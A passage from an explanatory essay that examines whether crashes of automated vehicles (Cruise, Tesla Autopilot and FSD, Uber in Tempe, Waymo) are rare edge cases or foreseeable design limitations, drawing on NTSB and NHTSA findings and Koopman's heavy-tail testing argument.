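Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, published an estimate of this sort. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, and then its software started to pull it over out of traffic while she was in front of or beneath it. The car dragged her about 20 feet and left her pinned under a tyre with critical injuries, according to Fortune (2023).

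Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After an impact, software called the collision detection subsystem selected the car's response based on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and which other road users were involved. In many cases the response was to pull over. In this crash, the subsystem wrongly classified the impact as one to the side of the car. Cruise then spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations of "comparable circumstances", and concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

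A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would need at least 1,000 years to cover that distance. The invented fleet above, at two million miles a week, would cover it in five to 50 weeks, so a single fault in its software would cause between one and ten such collisions a year.

Cruise's fleet was far smaller. Understanding AI reported that Waymo and Cruise together had driven a little over 4 million miles in San Francisco in roughly the first eight months of 2023. At that pace, they would take about 20 months to drive 10 million miles and nearly 17 years to drive 100 million. But robotaxi companies plan to grow, and a fault that might never recur in a small fleet would happen regularly in a large one. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless vehicles and told Fortune that it was working to make such events "even rarer".

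The estimate spans a tenfold range, which for the two-million-mile fleet is the difference between a yearly event and a nearly monthly one. Cruise's filing does not list the features that made a simulated scene comparable to the crash, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the range comes from scarce data and how much from uncertainty about which crashes count as similar. The filing also calls the crash a "singular incident" a few paragraphs after estimating how often a similar one would happen. Both can be true, because the faulty response can recur even if the full sequence of two drivers and one pedestrian never does.

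NHTSA was investigating a broader class of events than the one Cruise described in its recall. According to a later NHTSA summary, the investigation concerned pedestrians in the roadway and followed two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. Investigators had also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise described its recall as concerning what the car did after a collision, which excludes cases where a moving car only crowds a pedestrian. An estimate of once in 10 million miles or more for Cruise's class therefore could not have answered NHTSA's concern, even if it was accurate.

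### Three ways to choose a description

Every description of a crash yields a true frequency, so the choice of description has to depend on what the frequency is for. Three tests are worth trying on the fire truck example and the Cruise crash. The first keeps the features that caused the failure, the second keeps those that would change what a competent driver does, and the third keeps those that a designer could have listed beforehand.

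#### The features that caused the failure

For predicting the next crash, the most important details of a past crash are the ones that caused it. If the colour of the truck made no difference, a description that includes the colour will understate how often the car is in danger. Finding out which details mattered is difficult in practice, but a simulated reconstruction can identify many of them.

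Investigators would rebuild the scene from the car's recordings and run the original software in it. The simulated car should crash as the real one did; otherwise, the reconstruction can't be used to explain the crash. They would then change one detail, run the scene many times, and restore that detail before changing the next. A detail would stay in the description of the crash only if changing it makes the crash disappear.

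Here are invented results for a crash at dusk in which a car travelling at 65 mph hits a fire truck, after the van ahead changes lanes and reveals the truck 50 metres away.

| Detail changed | Crashes in 100 simulated runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 |
| An ordinary lorry replaces the fire truck | 96 |
| Daylight replaces dusk | 95 |
| The lane ahead is open, with no van | 2 |
| The van moves away when the truck is still 100 metres off | 4 |

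Given these results, the description would no longer include the fire truck or the poor light. The car fails when any stopped vehicle comes into view too late for the car to stop. If a tenth of all stopped vehicles appear from behind a car that changes lane, and one in 20 of those appears as late as 50 metres away, the dangerous scene occurs once per 200,000 miles. The fleet then encounters it ten times a week instead of twice. A longer following distance might prevent the crash, but more training images of fire trucks would not help.

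Investigators can check the description against the fleet's own record. If the cars have met this scene ten times a week for a year and crashed only once, the description must still be missing something that makes most of those encounters harmless. Perhaps the adjacent lane is usually empty and the cars swerve into it. Investigators would then have to vary the traffic in that lane.

Changing one detail at a time can miss real causes when each is enough to cause the crash by itself. Suppose dusk alone makes the camera fail, and the late appearance alone leaves too little room to brake. The car still crashes when investigators remove either one, so they wrongly discard both causes. To catch this, they have to change details in pairs. Ten details make 45 pairs, and if each detail has two settings, there are 1,024 combinations in all, which is manageable for one crash. A simulator may also render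 dusk more cleanly than a real camera records it, which would hide the fault the investigators are looking for.

The answer holds only for the software tested. Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car still in the October crash. The update therefore changed which scenes the car fails in, but not how often those scenes occur.

Cruise partly applied this test in its own account of the defect. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. That description omits the other driver, the most unusual part of the crash. By this description, someone who had tripped in the road would have been in the same danger. Cruise had good reason to omit the other driver if its simulations showed that the software responded the same way without him, but the filing does not give results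 for individual changes to the scenario.

Kidd's study is a rougher guide to causes in emergency braking. It counted crashes with at least one feature that earlier research had linked to weaker braking performance, such as a turning vehicle, a struck vehicle that was not a passenger vehicle, an icy road or a speed limit of 70 mph or more. At least one such feature was present in 14% of rear-end crashes. This doesn't prove that the features caused those crashes, but it suggests that when one does cause a crash, the crash's description will often be ordinary.

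#### The features that would change what a competent driver does

A competent driver brakes for a stopped vehicle whether it is red, white or covered in advertising. The same driver leaves more room behind a tall van because it blocks the view, slows down in poor light, and expects firefighters on foot near a fire truck. A crash description limited to details that change how a competent driver responds would therefore include the van, the light and the emergency crew, but leave out the paint and, in most cases, the exact angle of the truck.

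With this test, a system's own weaknesses don't make its task look unusual. If software recognises trucks from behind but misses them at 30 degrees, the causal test correctly includes the angle, which may make the failure look extremely rare. But a person would see a truck blocking the lane in either case, so measured by what the driving task demands, the car has failed in a common situation.

But a competent driver can also crash if a truck comes into view too late. Drivers show their competence earlier, in the gap they leave and the speed they choose, so the relevant scene begins several seconds before the truck becomes visible. A description that starts with the van's lane change leaves out the period in which a better driver would have acted differently.

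In the Cruise crash, the test picks out what happened after the first stop. A driver who has just hit someone and cannot see where that person is has a strong reason not to move the car until someone has checked. That reason holds whether or not another car threw the person into the car's path, and whether the impact was frontal or from the side. The crash therefore belongs to the class "collisions after which a person may be under the car". This class is broader than the one in the recall because it includes collisions that Cruise's software would have handled correctly.

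#### The features a designer could have written down beforehand

A description written after a crash can always be made to fit it. Researchers who pick a hypothesis after seeing the data have the same problem, and the usual solution is to set the categories in advance. Stopped vehicles had long been one of those categories. Wang's 84 scenarios include one for a stopped lead vehicle and follow a scheme from the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a federal research body, whose publications Wang traces back to 2003. IIHS began rating cars on a stopped-vehicle test in 2013. NHTSA's 2023 braking proposal set out three test scenarios for lead vehicles and four for pedestrians, and required pedestrian tests in both daylight and darkness.

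A vehicle can pass a test of the right type of scene even if the test speeds leave out most of the relevant crashes. The IIHS test ran at 12 and 25 mph, and about 85% of the 2022 models that IIHS had evaluated earned its top rating. In Kidd's analysis, however, only 3% of rear-end crashes matched the tested scene and happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less.

This test is weak because it depends on what a designer could have written down. A designer could have listed "emergency vehicle", "car ahead changes lane" and "poor light" separately, and a program could then have combined them, along with far more other combinations than anyone has time to examine. It is more useful to check what the developer did write down, which is a matter of record and distinguishes a scene the developer never listed from one it listed but tested badly.

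Cruise's subsystem already sorted collisions by location, severity and the other road users involved. The crash fitted one of its categories, but the software put it in the wrong one. The designers could also have asked what the car should do when the software misclassified a collision and a person might be underneath the car. They did not need to imagine a second driver throwing a pedestrian across a lane to ask this.

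## The argument that the crashes come from known design limitations

Critics of the "edge case" label usually argue from one crash at a time and leave some of their steps unstated. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The type of scene is common on the roads where people use the system.
2. The developer knew, or had written down, that the system handled such scenes poorly.
3. The crash followed from that weakness and not from rare details of the scene.
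4. A practical measure would have prevented the crash or made it much less likely.
5. "Edge case" therefore misdescribes the crash.

Crash records support the first premise for stopped vehicles and for pedestrians away from intersections. The other premises depend on evidence about a particular car and company. The third matters most, because a car with a well-known weakness can still crash for an unrelated and very unusual reason. The fourth allows for weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to fix, although the measure need not be a fix. A developer who cannot make a car detect stopped trucks reliably can still lower its speed, restrict the roads it may use, or make sure the driver is watching.

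The conclusion is only that the crashes are not edge cases in the everyday sense of rare events that nobody could have planned for. They could still be edge cases in Koopman's sense, which concerns training data.

### The fire truck in Culver City

On the morning of January 22, 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. A fire truck was parked diagonally across the lane ahead of them with its lights flashing, because of a collision on the other side of the freeway. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Three to four seconds before impact, the vehicle in front of the Tesla moved right to go around the truck. The cruise control no longer had a vehicle to follow, so it accelerated towards the 80 mph the driver had set. The system detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and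 sounded a warning. Emergency braking did not activate, and the car hit the truck at about 31 mph. The truck was empty, and the driver reported no injuries.

This was what engineers call a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stopped one. Tesla warned in the Model S owner's manual that the cruise control "may not brake/decelerate for stationary vehicles", especially in a cut-out above 50 mph. The Culver City car was going much slower than that, but the general warning still applied. The warning is strong evidence for the second premise. The driver told investigators that he had received a manual but had not read it.

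The same warning complicates the third premise, because Tesla was saying that the arrangement of the vehicles matters. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, also found that cut-outs were challenging for driver assistance systems when it evaluated them in 2018. The truck's diagonal position may have mattered too, since Tesla said that unusual shapes could delay classification.

But even with these details, the car had room to stop. It covered roughly 35 metres in the last three seconds before the crash. It needed about 11 metres to stop from 21 mph, allowing half a second to process the scene before braking firmly. The software did not recognise the truck in time to stop.

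One likely reason is that radar software often discounts echoes from stationary objects. It calculates closing speed from the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency as the distance to an object changes. If a car is doing 65 mph and the truck ahead is doing 50, the truck's echo shows a closing speed of 15 mph and stands out. A stopped fire truck has a closing speed of 65 mph, but so do the guardrail, the overhead sign and the bridge. To distinguish the truck, the software has to rely on position, which older automotive radar measured poorly. Many units could hardly measure height, and a radar that can only separate directions four degrees apart has a blur about 7 metres wide at 100 metres, which is nearly two lanes.

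Designers commonly made an exception for objects that the radar had already tracked in motion, so the software would keep tracking a car ahead that braked to a halt. A fire truck that was already parked when the radar first detected it has no such tracking history, and in a cut-out the software has only seconds to build one. The NTSB called stationary objects a challenge for makers of driver assistance generally. It did not trace the late detection in Culver City to this filtering, and investigators had no camera data, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

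The filtering avoids false braking, which is dangerous because a driver following closely may not be able to stop in time. Owners also tend to switch off a system that brakes without cause. Suppose a car passes five signs, gantries or bridges per mile and its software mistakes one in a thousand for an obstacle. It would brake for nothing five times in 1,000 miles. If it also met one stopped vehicle in its lane over that distance and braked for it, five of its six emergency stops would be false. These numbers are invented, but signs far outnumber obstacles on real roads.

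The danger of false braking depends on how hard the car brakes. NHTSA (2026) closed an investigation into Teslas that slowed suddenly with nothing ahead, after reports fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in early 2026. The agency found that the slowdowns had not cut the gap to following vehicles enough to lead to a collision, and judged the demonstrated hazard low. At least some false braking is therefore tolerable, but Tesla might still have caused crashes if it had made emergency braking far more sensitive in 2018.

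Tesla also had options that avoided most of this trade-off. The cruise control could have held its speed for a few seconds after the vehicle ahead swerved away, which would have delayed the driver very little. At 21 mph instead of 31, the impact would have had less than half the energy. Tesla could also have made Autopilot warn the driver sooner when his hands were off the wheel. Autopilot detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of the 29 minutes it was on. It detected no hands for the last 3 minutes 41 seconds and gave no warning, because at speeds between 8 and 25 mph it allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel before warning the driver. By the time NTSB published its findings in 2019, Tesla had cut that limit to two minutes.

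### The pedestrian in Tempe

The Culver City data don't show how the software interpreted the fire truck. There is much better evidence about the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car was a modified Volvo with a Level 4 design still under development, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. It had lidar, radar and cameras, and first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB published the record of how the software classified her after that.

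| Seconds before impact | Classification | Where the software expected the object to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
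| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

When someone walks steadily across a road, her past positions clearly show which way she is moving. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the positions it had recorded and treated her as a new object. With only one position, it couldn't estimate her direction. When a classification lasted long enough for a forecast, the software relied partly on the usual goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane.

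The software also did not assign a goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". NTSB's full report adds that the software could still predict a crossing from someone's observed speed, provided that it kept detecting the person and classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

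The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and another rule then delayed its response. In an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation needing braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking, the car suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the second began. If it could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it would only slow gradually and sound an alert. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

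The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of these rules' effect on the crash. With a correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact, the car would have had about 48 metres in which to stop, and it needed about 42 under Uber's limits on braking. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer stop in time, but immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph.

The bicycle probably helped make the classification unstable, because a person pushing one has the outline of neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist. This gives the rare-configuration view some support. Darkness supports it less, because radar and lidar do not need daylight and the car detected her in plenty of time. But unstable classification is a routine problem for perception software, and Uber's software would have discarded the object's history whatever the cause. In the terms of ISO 21448, the bicycle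 was probably part of the triggering condition, and the rule for discarding history was the insufficiency. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed.

The first premise is harder to establish for this stretch of road than for pedestrians in general. At NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of road with no sidewalk. A nearby concert probably raised the count, and NTSB does not report how many people crossed. But the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path and four signs telling people not to cross, so the city evidently expected some to cross. Uber allowed testing there at night and at up to 45 mph.

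The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Uber knew about the braking delay, which it had designed deliberately, relying on the operator to compensate for it. It also knew how its software assigned goals. But it is unclear from the published record whether anyone at Uber had noticed that an unstable label could combine with these two rules to hide a pedestrian for four seconds. The crash is therefore better described as the result of a foreseeable design limitation than a known one.

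Practical measures were available. After the crash, Uber let the car use its maximum allowed braking to reduce the severity of a collision, put a second operator in each car, and began monitoring operators in real time. It also worked with Volvo to keep the factory-fitted collision avoidance system active during tests. In a letter to the Department of Transportation, NTSB (2021) said that switching that system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

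### The driver's duty to supervise

Two fatal Tesla crashes test the fourth premise, because better emergency braking was not available. At Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and at Delray Beach in March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018) reports NTSB's finding that no carmaker's 2016 technology was designed to brake for crossing traffic. Tesla told owners that Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic. Yet NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the Delray Beach crash. Security officers at the farm entrance where it happened estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles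 used the entrance daily. NTSB concluded that both crash sites were clearly outside the operational design domain, but the software let drivers use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road they were on, so Tesla could have blocked this use, as NTSB had recommended after Williston. During a related investigation, Tesla replied that such limits don't apply to driver assistance "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The probable cause at Delray Beach included the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. NTSB also listed as contributing factors Tesla's failure to restrict where the system could be used and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking for such restrictions.

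Tesla's reply is the main objection to the argument about Level 2 cars. If the manufacturer has said that the system may miss a stopped truck and that the driver must watch for it, then the system has done no worse than promised, and the crash happened because the driver did not watch. The facts often support part of this. NHTSA calculated that the trailer at Williston should have been visible for at least seven seconds, which is ample time for a driver who is looking.

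NHTSA went on to study this question across hundreds of crashes. It opened an investigation in August 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA22-002) in June 2022. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes sixteen such crashes, including some with road maintenance trucks. All happened on controlled-access highways, so cross traffic and city streets could not explain them. Where there was video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all eleven crashes with detailed data, the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of these eleven drivers received no warning about their attention until the final minute, and four of those nine received none at all.

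These drivers crashed while doing what the car checked for, which weakens the objection that they had simply misused the system. NHTSA also said that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. It was foreseeable here because people are generally poor at monitoring and can become complacent when a system works reliably for long periods, as NTSB noted in its 2021 letter.

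By April 2024, when NHTSA closed the analysis, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another vehicle's fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 |
| The car left the road after losing grip, for example in the wet | 145 |
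| The car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it would have been visible for ten seconds or more in 19 of them, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight.

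If sudden appearances caused most of these crashes, the last number should be much larger. The Culver City crash, at three to four seconds, would fall in the shorter half. But NHTSA described the whole frontal group as crashes in which an attentive driver had time to avoid or soften the impact, so its selection may have left out some of the most sudden ones. Visibility to a person also doesn't prove that the scene was easy for the software, since a truck can be in plain view for ten seconds at an angle the network has never learned.

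The crash counts do not give a crash rate. NHTSA acknowledged that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. The agency relied instead on the circumstances of each crash and on comparisons with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. The other systems the agency tested let the driver nudge the steering and then resumed automatically, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off. This supports the fourth premise because competitors were already selling a design that kept drivers more involved.

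NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. It did not find that Tesla had to make Autopilot recognise every fire truck, which is the conclusion critics often draw. Autopilot's known limitation in detecting obstacles became dangerous because the system was also limited in how it kept drivers engaged. Even if Tesla never promised reliable detection, its defenders still have to answer for the limitation in driver engagement.

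In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, saying that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. According to Digital Trends (2026), Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. An over-the-air update made warnings more prominent, added checks and let the car suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had it. That June, a Tesla struck a police car parked with its emergency lights on at a crash scene in Fullerton, California, and an officer standing outside the police car jumped clear. Police said the driver admitted to using "self-driving mode" while on his phone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County*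 (2024).

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

All of those cases are now somewhat dated. The Culver City car had Tesla's first-generation Autopilot hardware, and in mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Tesla's more capable product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still a Level 2 system, but drivers use it on city streets as well as highways. The current dispute is about what happens when its cameras cannot see well.

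In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and says the agency will analyse six more recent incidents. The alleged defect is in the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one Full Self-Driving lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

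The first premise looks strong here. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation". Dense fog is an extreme condition, and so an edge case in the boundary sense, but low sun occurs daily on many roads.

NHTSA is still gathering evidence on the second. Tesla had given the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system cannot do. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the tests, messages and meeting notes behind the document. The title is suggestive, but the document could be a warning, a rejected proposal or a discussion of a single test. The dates are stronger evidence. Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update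 to the warning software the next day. This shows that Tesla saw something to improve by then, but not what it knew when it removed the radar.

Tesla's analysis complicates the fourth premise. Tesla said the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been on the cars. For the other six, a critic would have to identify a different measure, and restoring radar is an obvious candidate. Radar works through fog and glare and is best at tracking moving vehicles, so it could help with a slow car in fog. It could still leave the problem of stationary vehicles largely unsolved, since the Culver City car had radar and hit the fire truck anyway.

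The trade-off with false alarms comes up again in NHTSA's questions to Tesla. The agency asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and to say whether each one made the software miss more real hazards. It also asked why Tesla changed one warning about degraded performance from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. They matter a great deal to the third premise because they could show whether the software missed these vehicles for lack of a usable image or because Tesla had set its thresholds to avoid false alarms. An engineering analysis is an investigation, and it may end without NHTSA finding a defect.

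Tesla has advertised that Full Self-Driving can handle rare situations, which makes it harder for the company to blame rarity when the car crashes in a common one. In its letter, NHTSA quoted a company post claiming that the system can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare", and asked whether this and other posts were accurate.

### The patrol car in Fairfield

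The latest crash at an emergency scene happened on October 13, 2026, on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. California Highway Patrol officers had closed four lanes with flares and cones after a fatal collision and were diverting traffic into the slow lane, as CBS News' *Fairfield I-80 crash injures 2 CHP officers after Tesla hits patrol car* reported. At about 11:45 p.m., a Tesla drove through the closure at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

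The Fairfield scene strongly resembles those that led NHTSA to open its Autopilot investigation five years earlier, and only three months before the crash, NHTSA had told developers of automated driving systems that emergency scenes were not edge cases. But the crash does not prove that a known limitation remained unfixed. Digital Trends pointed out that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active at the moment of impact, and the highway patrol had not released the car's model or software version. The driver had a motive to blame the car because he had just injured two officers, and he may also have been mistaken about what it was doing while he slept.

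The car's data logs could settle much of this. If Full Self-Driving was off, the crash involved a sleeping driver and is not evidence of how the system handles emergency scenes. If it was on, investigators would need to know whether and when the software detected the cones, flares and patrol car. They would also need to know why the car kept going with its driver asleep. The highway patrol said in a statement published in Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) that the driver is responsible for what the car does. That is consistent with Level 2, but it doesn't address driver monitoring.

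Since 2024 Tesla's main check on attention has been a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to Digital Trends, the owner's manual says this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. The Fairfield crash happened shortly before midnight, but nobody has yet established whether the camera could see the driver.

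## The argument that rare configurations of common objects are the real problem

For every fire truck that an automated car has hit, such cars have passed a great many without trouble. People who blame the configuration start from those successes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Automated cars get through each common type of scene almost every time.
2. When they fail, they fail on a particular configuration, such as one angle or one order of events.
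3. There are too many configurations for anyone to list and test.
4. Together, the untested configurations carry much of the remaining risk.
5. Fixing the known types of scene will therefore leave much of the danger in place.

The first premise is plausible for robotaxis, although companies rarely publish the encounter counts needed to prove it. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars. In most similar scenarios, cars with automated driving systems were less likely to crash than human-driven cars, but they were about five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. Their performance is therefore uneven, as the second premise requires. But the study doesn't support the third premise,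 because dusk and turning are broad conditions that any tester could list.

Perception software can also fail because of how common objects line up in the image. For example, in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed it missing a person next to a light pole and someone in front of a dark vehicle.

### Counting the configurations

Suppose engineers describe every scene by 20 features, such as the angle of the nearest vehicle, the wetness of the road and the height of the sun, and allow five values for each. The number of possible scenes is

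5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625,

or about 95 trillion. A simulator running a million scenes a second would need three years to get through them.

The usual reply is that most of these scenes differ in ways that don't affect how the car responds. If only three of the 20 features affect its response, there are 5³ = 125 combinations, and a team can test them all.

Engineers seldom know in advance which three features matter, but they can check nearly every combination of three in relatively few simulated scenes. There are 1,140 ways to pick three features out of 20, and each trio has 125 possible settings, which makes 142,500 combinations. Each scene sets all 20 features at once, so it checks one combination from every trio. About 1,500 randomly chosen scenes would leave, on average, fewer than one of the 142,500 untested. If a failure needs five features to coincide, the same method takes about 55,000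 scenes, and if it needs ten, about 280 million. The figure of 95 trillion therefore proves little by itself, because the difficulty depends on how many features have to coincide before the car fails.

The reply has two weaknesses. Tests can miss a failure that lies between the tested values, as when software misses trucks at 30 degrees and the team tests only 0, 45 and 90. The list also contains only features somebody thought of, while a trained network may react to patterns that no engineer has named. The reply works best for a hand-written rule with a few inputs, such as the cruise control in Culver City, and much less well for an end-to-end network that reads raw images.

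### Koopman's heavy-tail arithmetic

A count of configurations also leaves out how often each one occurs. In the same 2018 talk, Koopman showed why this matters with a hypothetical car that meets an unsafe "surprise", something its developers did not think of, once per million miles on average. The team drives a billion test miles, meets about 1,000 surprises, and fixes every kind it sees. How much this helps depends on how many kinds there are.

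| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of any one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average number of times the team meets each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds the team sees | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises before the fixes | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

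In the second case, 99,000 kinds of surprise remain after the fixes. Each occurs once per 100 billion miles, so together they occur 0.99 times per million miles, or once every 1.01 million miles. A billion miles of testing has reduced the rate of surprises by 1%.

More testing makes surprises rarer, but slowly. The chance that the team has still not met a given kind after m miles is e^(−m/100 billion). The team must drive about 230 billion miles to find 90% of the kinds, which would increase the distance between surprises to ten million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman's summary of his position paper, concludes that a heavy tail could prevent a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process" from ever reaching acceptable safety.

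The example assumes that every kind of surprise is equally likely, which is surely false. Suppose instead that half of all surprises come from 50 fairly common kinds and half from 50,000 very rare ones. The same billion miles would then double the distance between surprises to about two million miles, after which progress would almost stop. A developer would see good results for years before reaching that limit.

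Koopman also assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise. A fix may remove thousands, for instance by correcting an assumption behind many failures, or it may remove none or create new ones.

His slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the fourth premise depends on whether the distribution really is heavy-tailed. A developer could learn a lot about this by counting repeats in its own records. With 100 kinds of surprise, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises would be of a kind seen more than once, while with 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be one-offs. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of one-offs so far, which is 99% in the second case. The developer would have to fix its categories beforehand, because a narrow enough description makes every surprise a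 one-off.

Companies do not publish such records. The publicly known failures include many repeated ones, such as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes. Fixing those would bring real gains, whatever is in the tail. The argument depends on failures that look more like one-offs, and some of those are also public.

### The details that defeated the cars

#### The towed pickup in Phoenix

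On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backward-facing pickup at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "rare scenario" and says the software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck.

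The software failed because the pickup stayed at an angle to the truck towing it. A towed vehicle normally lines up behind the truck on a straight road and swings out only in turns. Waymo's explanation implies that the cars detected the pickup but mispredicted its motion. The company did not publish the forecast, but the software may have expected the pickup to travel in the direction it was pointing and so leave the lane.

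The arrangement was rare, but it may have violated a much more general assumption, that vehicles move in the direction they are pointing. A skidding car and a van rolling backwards down a hill violate it too, so an engineer could have tested for this without imagining a badly hitched pickup. Waymo began sending out a fix nine days after the crashes and finished on January 12, 2024. The recall covered as many as 444 vehicles, according to *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*.

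#### The articulated bus in San Francisco

On March 23, 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists three things that had to happen in order: the car saw both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front one, and within a few seconds the bus slowed down close to the car. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. In Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023), Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph.

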